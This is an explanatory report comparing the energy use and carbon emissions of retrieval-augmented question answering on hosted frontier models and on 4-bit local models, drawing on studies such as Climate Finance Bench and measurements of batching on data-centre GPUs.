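# Carbon Emissions of Question Answering over Retrieved Documents: Hosted Frontier Models and 4-Bit Local Models Compared

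## How a retrieval pipeline answers a question and how its emissions are counted

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a large language model to answer questions about a collection of documents. A search component finds the passages relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from those passages instead of relying on its training data alone. These retrieval pipelines are now common in work with medical literature, legal contracts and company filings.

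An organisation that builds a retrieval pipeline can use either a hosted model or a local one. Hosted models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, run on a provider's servers and answer questions through an API (a programming interface, usually over the internet). The organisation runs a local model on hardware that it owns or rents directly. Local models tend to be small, and users often compress their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so that they fit on a single graphics card.

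Either choice uses electricity, and generating electricity usually emits greenhouse gases. It is not obvious which choice emits less, because a small model needs far less arithmetic for each word, but a provider's server handles many people's requests at once and spreads its fixed energy use over them. *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) puts the emissions of two leading hosted models of 2024 at ten to twelve times those of a compressed local model. Judging such a ratio requires knowing what the pipeline does and what the figures count.

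### From a company report to an answer

This section uses the same study as a running example. The researchers, most of them at the Institut Louis Bachelier in France, collected 33 corporate climate and sustainability reports, and analysts wrote ten questions with reference answers for each. One question is whether the company has a decarbonisation trajectory compatible with 1.5 °C or 2 °C of warming. The evidence for an answer may be spread over several pages of a document hundreds of pages long.

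Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. Software extracts the text from the PDF and cuts it into chunks, here of about 2,048 tokens each. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 204 tokens so that a sentence at a boundary keeps some of its context. A small neural network called an embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The vectors go into a searchable index.

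Indexing happens once, so its emissions per question fall as more questions are asked. Mankour and colleagues estimated that indexing all 33 reports emitted 0.10 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, the common unit for greenhouse gases). This is 0.30 g for each of their 330 questions, which is not negligible compared with the 0.70 g they report for answering a question with their smallest compressed model. Over 33,000 questions, it would be 0.003 g each.

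The embedding model also turns the question into a vector, and the search component returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to it. In the simpler of the study's two configurations, the 12 closest chunks went directly to the language model. Vector similarity works well for paraphrases but less well for exact figures and units, so the second configuration combined it with BM25, a keyword-matching score, which was given a weight of 25%.

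It also added a reranker, a second model that scores how well a passage matches the question. The reranker is typically a cross-encoder, which processes the question and passage together. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes reranking as more accurate than the first search but needing more computation, so pipelines apply it only to a short list. Here the short list had 20 chunks, of which the best eight went through directly and the cross-encoder picked four of the other twelve.

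The software then assembles a prompt from an instruction to answer using the retrieved chunks and to say when the information is missing, three sample answers, the 12 chunks and finally the question. If every chunk is full, the chunks total 12 × 2,048 = 24,576 tokens. The researchers capped the answer at 512 tokens, so the model's input is nearly all retrieved text and much longer than its output.

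Of these stages, the language model usually takes the longest. The benchmark *RAGMark* (2026) timed each stage on two Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most language models). The collection held 9.2 million Wikipedia passages, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered from ten of them. Embedding the question took about 7 milliseconds and the search about 27. The language model took 322 milliseconds to produce its first token and another 204 to finish. The two GPUs used a total of 194 joules per question, or about 0.05 watt-hours (Wh; one watt-hour is 3,600 joules).

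Search can use much more energy in other set-ups. Guo, Gao and Bogner (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption*, tested a company's pipeline in which the processor compared each question with half a million chunks one by one. Switching to an approximate index cut the energy of the whole system by almost 60%, but some of that saving came from passing fewer documents to the model, and the number of correct answers fell by 22% to 32%. Still, an estimate can safely leave out retrieval only if the search is known to use little energy.

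### Inside the language model

A model's size is its number of parameters, which here means its weights. As a rule of thumb, each parameter takes two arithmetic operations per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion operations per token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters at a time, because a small routing network selects a few blocks of weights, called "experts", for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic it does per token.

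Neither number is enough to predict energy use. Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025), in *From Prompts to Power*, measured well over a hundred model variants and found that parameter count alone explained about half the variation in energy per prompt. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, found that a mixture-of-experts model used up to 54% more energy than an ordinary model with a similar number of active parameters. This matters for hosted models because outsiders often have to guess even the parameter count.

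The model handles a prompt in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once. The chip fetches a block of weights from memory and applies it to many tokens before fetching the next block, so memory traffic per token is small. The chip's calculation speed therefore limits how fast prefill runs.

In the second phase, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip must read all the active weights from memory again for each token. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, that is 16 GB per token, or 3,200 GB for a 200-token answer. The chip's arithmetic units are partly idle while this data arrives, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of decoding.

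A language model relates each token to the earlier ones using two vectors per token in each layer, a key and a value. These do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in a key-value cache during prefill and adds to it with each new token. Without the cache, decode would be even slower, because the model would have to process the entire prompt again at every step. APXML's *Llama 3.1 8B* gives the cache's size as 128 KB of memory per token for that model, which comes to about 3 GB for a full prompt of 24,576 tokens. The chip has to read the cache as well as the weights at each decode step.

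Batching reduces the waste in decode. The server processes several requests together, and each time it reads the weights, it generates one new token for every request. Eric Schreiber, writing for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes the weights as a fixed overhead in each decode step that the whole batch shares. In one test by Caravaca and colleagues, processing a hundred prompts together took less than three times the energy of processing one.

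Memory limits the batch size because each request needs its own key-value cache, and these caches are large when prompts are long. An 80 GB GPU holding a 16 GB model has room for about twenty 3 GB caches. Batching also requires enough simultaneous requests. A provider with millions of users has enough at most hours of the day, but an analyst with a workstation usually runs one request at a time.

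The local user's main remedy is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits and introduces some rounding error. Weights usually take 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB. At 4 bits, or half a byte, it needs 8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 GB. The real requirement is somewhat higher because memory must also hold scaling factors for the rounded weights, the key-value cache and temporary buffers. When Mankour and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, its GPU memory use fell from 16 GB to 6 GB. Quantization should also save energy because the chip reads less data at each decode step, but the amount saved depends on the number format and on how well the chip handles 4-bit values.

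### The emissions formula

Turning all this into grams takes a convention about what to count. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, the basis of an international standard, adds the emissions from a system's electricity to a share of the emissions from making its hardware. With the overhead of the data centre written out, the formula is:

**emissions = equipment energy × PUE × carbon intensity + share of embodied emissions**

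Equipment energy is the electricity the computers use, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). The specification includes electricity used by hardware reserved for the system, even when that hardware is idle.

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the electricity a data centre draws divided by what its computing equipment uses. The rest of the electricity goes mostly to cooling and power conversion. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Google's data centres average 1.09, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

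Carbon intensity is the emissions per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. It depends on the grid, the hour, and whether the calculation includes a company's purchases of clean power.

Embodied emissions come from making and disposing of the hardware. One question's share is the device's total multiplied by the fraction of the device's lifespan that the question takes up and by the fraction of the device reserved for it. In the specification's example, a device has 1,000 kg of embodied emissions and a life of four years, so each hour accounts for about 28 g. A question that occupied the whole device for ten seconds would then account for about 0.08 g. This assumes the device is busy all its life. If it is reserved but idle for most of the day, each question's share is larger.

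Take a question that uses 2 Wh, on a grid with 349 gCO2e/kWh, the figure that Mankour and colleagues used for the United States. Set PUE to 1 and leave embodied emissions out:

0.002 kWh × 1 × 349 gCO2e/kWh = 0.70 gCO2e

This matches the study's figure for its 4-bit Llama model. With a PUE of 1.09, the result would be 0.76 g, and adding the embodied share from the ten-second example would bring it to about 0.84 g.

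Any such figure also needs a functional unit, the quantity by which emissions are divided. According to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*, the standard's extension for AI systems allows tokens as the unit for language models. Tokens work well for a provider tracking its own efficiency but less well for comparing models, since some models write much more than others. In *Climate Finance Bench*, DeepSeek R1 used about five times as many output tokens per answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got about the same share of questions right. Counting per question avoids that problem, though it treats right and wrong answers as equal.

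### Three ways to obtain the energy figure

Approximate values for carbon intensity and PUE can be looked up. Energy use is harder to determine, and the method depends on who has access to the machine.

The most direct method is to measure the computer's power draw. A meter at the wall socket captures all of it, but sensors in the chips are more convenient, and software can read them many times a second. Nvidia's management library reports the power of the GPU, and Intel's RAPL interface reports the power of the processor and memory. Guo and colleagues used both on a machine in their university's laboratory. Measurements on rented machines are often incomplete. Caravaca and colleagues could read the GPU's power on Google's cloud but not the processor's.

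A GPU sensor misses much of the energy used to answer a prompt. When Elsworth and colleagues measured Google's own servers at the power supply, the AI chips accounted for only 58% of the energy of a median text prompt. Processors and memory, idle machines and data-centre overhead used the rest.

A cruder method is to multiply a chip's rated power by its running time. Mankour and colleagues did this for their local models, which ran on a rented Nvidia P100 GPU rated at 250 watts. In their worked example, the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B ran for 4.70 hours to answer 330 questions, so the GPU used an estimated 1.18 kWh. Adding 0.27 kWh for the processor and memory brought the total to 4.4 Wh, or 1.5 g of emissions, per question. Their summary figure of 2.79 g for the same model also includes the evaluation of the answers. The method tends to overstate the GPU's energy use, since a chip that spends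 much of its time waiting for memory rarely draws its full rated power.

The user of a hosted model cannot use either method, because they can time the response but cannot tell how many chips worked on it or how many other requests shared them. They have to model the server instead, assuming a parameter count, a type of hardware, a batch size and a PUE, and calculate the energy from the number of tokens. EcoLogits works in roughly this way and returns a range. *Climate Finance Bench* used EcoLogits for its hosted figures and took the upper end of the range.

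Such models can underestimate or overestimate energy use. Fernandez and colleagues found that estimates from operation counts or theoretical chip utilisation are well below the energy GPUs actually use, while Elsworth and colleagues measured far less energy per prompt than many outside estimates. Providers can measure their own servers, as Google did, but a published median for a chat assistant is a poor guide to the energy used by a 24,000-token prompt.

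Comparisons of local and hosted models therefore tend to use figures calculated in different ways. In *Climate Finance Bench*, the local figures are based on rated power and exclude PUE and embodied emissions, even though the rented GPU was in a data centre. The hosted figures are upper estimates from an emissions model that applies a PUE. The SCI specification requires the same method on both sides of a comparison. Part of the tenfold gap may therefore come from the difference in accounting, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

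## The case that small local models emit less

Several research groups argue that an organisation can cut the emissions of its retrieval pipeline by running a small model itself. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A larger model uses more energy to answer a question.
- Storing a small model's weights in 4 bits reduces its energy use further and costs little accuracy.
- Retrieved text narrows the accuracy gap. When the facts are in the prompt, the model only has to find them and put them into words, which a small model can do nearly as well as a large one.
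- A large model's extra emissions therefore exceed what its remaining advantage in accuracy is worth.

Mankour and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They describe hosted models' emissions as disproportionate to the improvement in performance. They write that organisations that put sustainability first can already choose lighter models and have people review the answers.

### Local pipelines compared with hosted models

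The 33 reports in *Climate Finance Bench* come from large listed companies, mostly in Europe and North America, and cover all 11 sectors of a standard industry classification. Some of the 330 questions can be answered with a fact stated directly in the report. Others require a number that the model may have to calculate, such as emissions per million dollars of revenue, or a conclusion drawn from several statements. Seven analysts wrote the reference answers, and two specialists in sustainability reporting settled the doubtful cases.

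The rented P100 GPU for the local models was an older data-centre chip with 16 GB of memory. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on it, both with its original weights and at 4 bits. They tested Mistral NeMo 12B only at 4 bits, since its original weights take up 24 GB and would not have fitted. The hosted models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model answered the questions under both retrieval set-ups, the minimal one with vector similarity alone and the hybrid one with keyword matching and a reranker.

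The table gives the study's emissions per question, with each figure also expressed as a multiple of the lowest.

| Model | Where it ran | Emissions (gCO2e per question) | Multiple of 4-bit Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | Local | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, 4-bit | Local | 1.15 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncompressed | Local | 2.79 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | Hosted | 7.18 ± 4.00 | 10.3 |
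| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hosted | 8.15 ± 4.52 | 11.6 |

The hosted figures have wide margins, and at their lower ends the hosted models emit 4.5 and 5.2 times as much as the 4-bit Llama, down from roughly 10 and 12 times. Much of the gap also depends on quantization, which by the study's figures cut Llama's emissions fourfold. The hosted models emitted only 2.6 and 2.9 times as much as the uncompressed Llama, and at the lower ends of the margins the difference almost disappears. An organisation that runs an 8-billion-parameter model uncompressed can therefore expect a much smaller benefit, even on the study's upper estimates for the hosted models.

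With minimal retrieval, the small models answered 35% to 40% of the questions correctly and the two hosted models 50% to 55%. This gap of about 15 points over 330 questions is too large to be chance. Quantization changed Llama's score by no more than two percentage points. The main argument for local models is that the hosted models gave only about 1.4 times as many correct answers but produced ten to twelve times the emissions.

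Claude with hybrid retrieval scored 62%, the best result in the study. Two other large models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen2.5 72B, scored 60% and 44% with the same retrieval. Both ran on the cloud company Nebius's servers, and the researchers had no energy data to estimate their emissions. Size alone does not guarantee accuracy, since Qwen has nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and did only a little better than the small models had done with simpler retrieval.

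The benchmark gives less support to the premise about retrieval. Every model received retrieved text, so the results can't show how large the accuracy gap between large and small models would have been without it. Mankour and colleagues also report that hybrid retrieval helped large models but could lower the accuracy of small or heavily compressed ones, so better retrieval seems to have widened the gap in this study.

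In *Accurate and Energy Efficient*, Vrettos and Klontzas (2025) report a result even more favourable to local models, as their local pipeline was more accurate and used less energy. They wanted a pipeline that a hospital could run without sending patient data to an outside company. They drew 1,000 multiple-choice questions from two public datasets. Half describe a patient, in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and half concern the findings of biomedical papers. Five open models with at most 8 billion parameters answered the questions on a workstation with a 32 GB Nvidia GPU, using passages from the Cecil textbook of medicine.

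Llama 3.1 8B scored highest of the five, with 58.5% correct. OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini got 57% and DeepSeek's hosted model got 47.5%. Both hosted models searched the web and did not have the textbook passages, so the test compared whole systems and is weak evidence of how well each model uses the same text.

The local model's lead over o4-mini is also uncertain. Vrettos and Klontzas call it statistically significant, but their confidence interval for o4-mini runs from 50% to 64%, which includes the local model's score. An interval that wide would be expected from about 200 questions. The local model's interval is much narrower and fits the full 1,000, so the hosted models may have answered only a subset. It is safer to read the result as a rough tie between the local pipeline and o4-mini.

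Monitoring software logged 1.1 kWh for the local pipeline over the 1,000 questions, or 1.1 Wh each. The researchers could not meter the hosted models, so they assumed 3 Wh per prompt for both. This number came from an earlier estimate for a simple prompt to GPT-4, a different model. For DeepSeek they also had a press report that a 70-billion-parameter version produced 0.07 tokens per joule. With an average answer of 900 tokens, that gives:

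900 tokens ÷ 0.07 tokens per joule ≈ 12,900 joules ≈ 3.6 Wh

They settled on 3 Wh and considered it generous to the hosted models, because the online DeepSeek model has 671 billion parameters and both services also searched the web. The result of the energy comparison still depends directly on this assumption. If o4-mini used 1 Wh per question, the local pipeline would have used slightly more energy than the hosted one.

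The paper's abstract says that the local pipeline used "172% less electricity usage than o4-mini". This cannot be literally true, because using 100% less electricity already means using none. The percentage comes from dividing the difference by the local figure:

(3 − 1.1) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.73

So o4-mini used about 173% more electricity than the local pipeline, given the assumed 3 Wh. To find how much less the local pipeline used, one has to divide by o4-mini's figure instead:

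(3 − 1.1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.63

The saving is about 63%. For emissions, the study reports totals of 473 g for the local pipeline, using Greece's carbon intensity, and 1,140 g for o4-mini, using Germany's. The o4-mini total is 2.4 times as high.

The local measurement also has a problem, though correcting it would probably lower the local model's estimated emissions. It attributes about 1 kWh of the 1.1 kWh to the processor and only 0.07 kWh to the GPU. At 2.99 seconds per question, the run took about 50 minutes, so the processor would have had to draw about 1.2 kilowatts throughout. Workstation processors normally draw a few hundred watts at most. The other local models' figures imply almost the same processor power, which suggests that the software estimated it incorrectly.

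Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *As We May Search*, also argue for local pipelines mainly on privacy grounds. Their pipeline, run on an Apple M1 laptop with 16 GB of memory, searched 10,000 Wikipedia passages and gave the best five to a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, which wrote a short answer. The laptop's processor and GPU drew an average of 23.1 watts for 4.36 seconds per question, or about 0.027 Wh. The 4-bit Llama's emissions in *Climate Finance Bench* imply far more, 2 Wh per question. The laptop chip is more efficient than a P100, but the prompts were also far shorter than 12 chunks of up to 2,048 tokens.

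The accuracy comparison used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which received the same five passages as the local model. On the 147 questions that had a reference answer, the local model's reply contained that answer 56% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 60% of the time. The difference is about six questions, too few to say with confidence that the hosted model was better.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used published estimates to put the hosted model's energy use at about 0.4 Wh per query, more than 14 times the laptop's figure. But the estimate was for GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, which they had tested for accuracy. A fair ratio would use GPT-4o-mini's energy, which is probably lower. The researchers call the comparison approximate and note that nobody metered the two set-ups together.

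A different choice of figures can remove most of the local model's advantage. In *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication*, a local 8-billion-parameter model used about 0.168 Wh per reply, compared with a published figure of about 0.24 Wh for a hosted text prompt. The hosted figure is only 1.4 times as high, even though it includes the processor, idle machines and data-centre overhead, while the local figure covers only the GPU. The replies were small talk with patients and used no retrieved documents, so the local figure is weak evidence of how much energy a pipeline with long prompts would use.

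None of these four studies measured a hosted model's energy use. The three that give it in watt-hours use figures of 0.24, 0.4 and 3 Wh. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and prompts, but a local pipeline can look slightly better or many times better depending on which figure is used.

### Small and large models on the same hardware

Researchers who run both models themselves can measure the energy each one uses without guessing about a provider's servers. These studies provide the best evidence on how model size affects energy use, but they cannot settle the comparison with a hosted model, because the researchers do not run the large model as a provider would.

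In *Tug of Watts*, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters on one Nvidia A40 GPU. The models answered medical questions without retrieval, both before and after fine-tuning (further training on the task). A sensor measured the GPU's power draw, and software estimated the power draw of the processor and memory.

The larger models generally used more energy and were more accurate. Among the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3, the 0.6-billion-parameter model used 0.031 kWh for the test and got 49.5% right, while the 14-billion-parameter model used 0.089 kWh and got 81.0% right. Sudhi and colleagues express this as 187% more energy for 64% more accuracy, and regard the extra energy as disproportionate. The two percentages are hard to compare because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model starting from 49.5% could improve by at most 102%. Energy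 use also less than tripled while the number of parameters rose 23-fold.

When the models came from different families, the smaller one did not always use less energy. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B used slightly less energy than Qwen3 4B and was about as accurate. In Vrettos and Klontzas's pipeline, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma used more than twice as much energy as Llama 3.1 8B and took more than twice as long per question.

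In *Smaller, Smarter, Greener*, Heavey and Cook (2026) tested whether retrieval can make up for a model's smaller size. They compared small models that had retrieved text with larger ones that did not, using the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They estimated emissions for both groups with CodeCarbon, a program that tracks a computer's energy use and converts it to emissions.

On Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions, models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters achieved higher F1 scores with retrieved text than models with 12 to 32 billion. The F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. The smaller models' emissions were also lower, in some cases by as much as 90%. On HotpotQA, where a question typically requires facts from more than one passage, retrieval always improved the F1 score but did not always reduce emissions.

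This is good evidence that retrieved text can substitute for what a larger model has learned in training, but weaker evidence for choosing a small model in a retrieval pipeline, because the large models in the comparison had no retrieved text. An organisation with its own documents would supply passages to whichever model it used, because even a large model could hardly answer questions about a private contract or an unpublished report without them.

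Smits and Walkowiak (2026), in *Evaluating Cost-Efficiency of LLMs in a RAG Setup on Polish Wikipedia*, gave every model the same retrieved text, so their comparison is closer to the choice an organisation faces. Their pipeline found 100 passages for each question, and a reranker kept the best ten. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, plus 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the largest, on 1,000 questions from a Polish dataset.

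GPT-4o judged each pair of answers five times to reduce the effect of chance, putting factual correctness first. The Bradley–Terry statistical model then turned the wins, losses and ties into ratings with an average of 1. To measure energy, the researchers sent each model 100 questions, one after another, and took readings from the server's power supply. The models ran on an Nvidia H100, a much newer data-centre GPU than the P100, and the uncompressed 70-billion-parameter model needed two.

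| Model | Weights | Quality rating | Energy per question (Wh) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM 70B | 16-bit | 1.29 | 6.0 | 255 |
| PLLuM 12B | 16-bit | 1.27 | 0.98 | 235 |
| PLLuM 70B | 8-bit | 1.21 | 17.5 | 223 |
| Bielik 11B | 16-bit | 1.06 | 2.8 | 670 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 16-bit | 0.80 | 1.2 | 386 |
| PLLuM 70B | 4-bit | 0.73 | 12.0 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16-bit | 0.63 | 1.2 | 173 |

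PLLuM 12B used 84% less energy per question than PLLuM 70B, and the judge rated their answers almost equally. Because both models also received the same passages, this is the strongest result in favor of local models among the studies that measured energy use on both sides of the comparison. Smits and Walkowiak suggest that once the information is in the prompt, the model mainly has to extract and combine it, and that this takes less capacity than recalling facts.

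The advantage did not continue below 12 billion parameters. The two smallest models used slightly more energy per question than PLLuM 12B and gave clearly worse answers. Bielik 4.5B used more energy because it wrote longer answers. Gemma 3 4B wrote shorter answers but used more energy per token, which the researchers attribute to serving software that handles PLLuM 12B's design more efficiently. The evidence therefore favours a mid-sized model whose weights need about 23 GB of memory, which is more than many workstation GPUs have.

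The compressed versions of the large model do not fit the argument. The 4-bit version used twice as much energy per question as the original, even though its answers were only a third as long. It also had one of the lowest ratings. Smits and Walkowiak think it used more energy because the software had to convert the compressed weights back to 16 bits during the run. They caution that other 4-bit formats may behave differently.

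The 6.0 Wh figure for the 70-billion-parameter model may also be too high for a hosted service. The model had two powerful GPUs to itself and handled one question at a time. A provider would normally run many requests together on such hardware, which could use far less energy per question.

### The premises that opponents dispute

Opponents mainly dispute the claim that a large hosted model uses more energy per query than a small local one, arguing that batching on shared servers can outweigh the difference in model size. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) puts hosted models at about 1.6 Wh per query and models on a Mac Studio workstation at 5.9 to 10.3 Wh. The hosted figure is an estimate, and the local models tested were very large.

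The claim that 4-bit storage saves energy is also disputed, because results from the compressed PLLuM models showed that using less memory does not guarantee a more efficient run.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) challenges the premise that retrieval narrows the accuracy gap. Ordinary retrieval lowered the overall accuracy of all five models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. Even when given a passage that contained the answer, a 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer unaided.

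The conclusion that the extra accuracy is not worth its emissions is open to dispute even if all the energy figures are right. It depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who relies on it, and none of the studies that favour local models quantified that harm.

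## The case that large shared servers emit less

A provider's server answers many people's questions at the same time, while a model on a workstation usually serves one person. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, argues that this matters more than which model is running. By Adolf's account, the energy per token for the same weights on the same chip can vary tenfold in either direction with the number of users. The case for shared servers runs as follows:

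1. During decode, a server reads the weights once per step, however many requests it is handling.
2. Providers with many users can keep their batches full.
3. Data-centre chips do more work per joule than desktop hardware, and data centres spend little extra electricity on cooling.
4. A large model that many people share can therefore use less energy per question than a small model that serves one person.

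A large model also has many more weights to read, so the conclusion holds only if sharing saves more than the extra size costs.

### One reading of the weights for many users

A simple formula gives the energy of decode:

**energy per token ≈ server power × time per decode step ÷ requests in the batch**

Take Llama 3.1 8B with 16 GB of weights on an Nvidia H100, which draws up to 700 watts and reads about 3,350 GB from memory per second. Reading the weights takes 16 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 0.0048 seconds. If nothing else took time, the energy per token would be:

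- for one request, 700 W × 0.0048 s ÷ 1 ≈ 3.4 joules
- for 32 requests, 700 W × 0.0048 s ÷ 32 ≈ 0.1 joules

The real gain is smaller because the chip must also read each request's key-value cache, so each step takes longer as the batch grows. The next table includes these caches, which take up 0.25 GB for a 2,048-token prompt and 3 GB for a full 24,576-token retrieval prompt.

| Prompt (tokens) | Requests in batch | Data read per step (GB) | Energy per token (J) |
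|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | 16.25 | 3.4 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24 | 0.16 |
| 24,576 | 1 | 19 | 4.0 |
| 24,576 | 20 | 76 | 0.79 |

With the short prompt, a batch of 32 cuts the energy per token about 22-fold. With the long prompt, memory limits the batch to about 20 requests, which cuts the energy fivefold. Even with unlimited memory, the energy could not fall below about 0.6 joules per token, because reading one 3 GB cache uses that much. The calculation is rough, since real chips do not reach their full bandwidth and their power varies with load, but it shows why document questions gain less from sharing than short chats do.

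The chip's calculation speed also limits very large batches. Past that limit, extra requests lengthen the step almost in proportion. Prefill is usually at the limit already, so batching hardly helps it. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*, saw both effects when they measured Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. Prefill energy per processed token was the same at every batch size. Decode used less energy per token in larger batches, but the reduction levelled off at around four requests. Overall, energy per processed token fell only to about 65% of its value for a single request.

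That test used static batching, in which a group of requests starts together and the software pads the shorter prompts to the length of the longest. The chip uses energy to process the padding. At a batch size of 16, the energy per real prompt token was nearly 25% higher than at a batch size of two. Modern servers instead use continuous batching, which lets new requests join as others finish. This helps only when there is enough traffic. Fernandez and colleagues found that at small batch sizes the scheduling overhead outweighed the benefit.

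Energy per token can also fall even when no energy is saved. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) points out that a longer answer spreads a request's fixed energy use over more tokens, which lowers the energy per token even though the request uses more energy in total. This is another reason to count energy per request.

### Measured savings on a data-centre server

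In a second experiment, Delavande and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face measured energy per request. They sent 10,000 requests to Llama models on H100s and varied how the requests arrived. The baseline used a standard software library that handled one request at a time. The other runs used a dedicated serving program with continuous batching.

| Model | How the server handled requests | GPUs | Energy per request (Wh) |
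|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One at a time | 1 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continuous batching, requests in bursts | 1 | 0.0096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continuous batching, one arrival every 500 ms | 1 | 0.0011 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Continuous batching | 4 | 0.024 |

The batched 70-billion-parameter model used a fifth as much energy per request as the unbatched 8-billion-parameter one. The formula explains how this is possible. The large model's 16-bit weights take up 140 GB, nearly nine times as much as the small model's. When at least nine requests share each reading of the weights, the large model reads less weight data per token than the small model serving one user. Four GPUs draw four times the power of one but also read four times as fast, so the energy per gigabyte is similar.

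Splitting a model across chips adds overhead. Fernandez and colleagues found that spreading an 8-billion-parameter model over four GPUs raised its energy use by 55% for single requests. If the same overhead applied to the 70-billion-parameter model, it would need about 14 requests per batch to break even.

The experiment is good evidence that batching matters, but several of its figures need careful interpretation. Batching alone does not explain the 12.5-fold improvement for the 8-billion-parameter model, because the serving program is also faster than the standard library. The paper describes the baseline's weights as 16-bit in one place and 32-bit in another. If they were 32-bit, some of the saving also came from using smaller weights.

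The lowest figure, for evenly spaced requests, cannot be the server's total energy use. Delavande and colleagues give the H100's idle power as about 120 watts. Over the 500 milliseconds between requests, an idle GPU would use 60 joules, or 0.017 Wh, which is 15 times the reported energy per request. The reported hundredfold saving from better timing should therefore not be used to estimate a hosted query's energy use.

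The figure for the 70-billion-parameter model also looks low. Prompts in the study averaged about 1,200 tokens, and at two operations per parameter per token, the model needs 168 trillion operations to process one prompt. Four H100s running at their peak rate and full power would use about 0.033 Wh on this step alone, more than the 0.024 Wh reported for the whole request. At a more realistic 60% of the peak rate, the step would use 0.055 Wh. Unless the serving test used shorter prompts, the large model's true advantage over the unbatched small one was probably much less than fivefold.

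### How full the servers are and how efficient the hardware is

A provider gets the full benefit of batching only while enough requests are arriving. *WattGPU* (2026) cites measurements from online services run by industry leaders, in which GPUs were ready to work but idle for 14% to 76% of the time, and this idling used 7% to 65% of their energy. If idling uses 65% of the energy, the total per request is 1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9 times the energy used to process it, compared with 1.08 times if idling uses 7%. The worst case would reduce a 12.5-fold saving to about fourfold, not counting any energy the local machine uses while idle.

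The result of a comparison can depend on how it divides up idle power. The Boettiger Lab, a research group in Berkeley, California, publishes live emissions figures for the models on its machines. In its worked example, a small Nvidia GB10 computer draws 11 watts while processing 40 prompt tokens and generating one token per second. The lab estimates that a commercial frontier model would need 24 H100s, which would draw 5,400 watts when idle and another 26 watts to do the same work. It concludes that its own machine uses 493 times less energy.

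This assumes that the whole commercial cluster serves one lab. If 100 such labs shared it, each would account for 54 watts of idle power and 26 watts of active power, or 80 watts in total. The ratio would fall from 493 to about 7. The GB10 would still use less energy, but it also runs a much smaller model. Both figures depend on the lab's guess at the size of a commercial one.

Part of the data centre's hardware advantage comes from memory that uses less energy to move data. Adolf cites a 2017 study led by Nvidia, in which moving one bit took about 3.9 picojoules in the stacked memory of data-centre GPUs and about 14 in ordinary graphics memory. At those rates, reading the 35 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model's 4-bit weights takes 1.1 joules on a server and 3.9 on a desktop card. Memory has improved since then, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

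*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the chips more directly by running identical models on both kinds of hardware, one query at a time. The server chips achieved at least 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the local chips. This metric divides by average power and ignores how long a query takes, so it can't be converted directly into watt-hours. Still, the result suggests that better chips contribute much less to the provider's advantage than batching does.

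A powerful chip can be a disadvantage when it is lightly used. *WattGPU* reports that running Llama 3.1 8B at low load can take up to 43% less power on an Nvidia A30, a smaller data-centre GPU, than on an H100.

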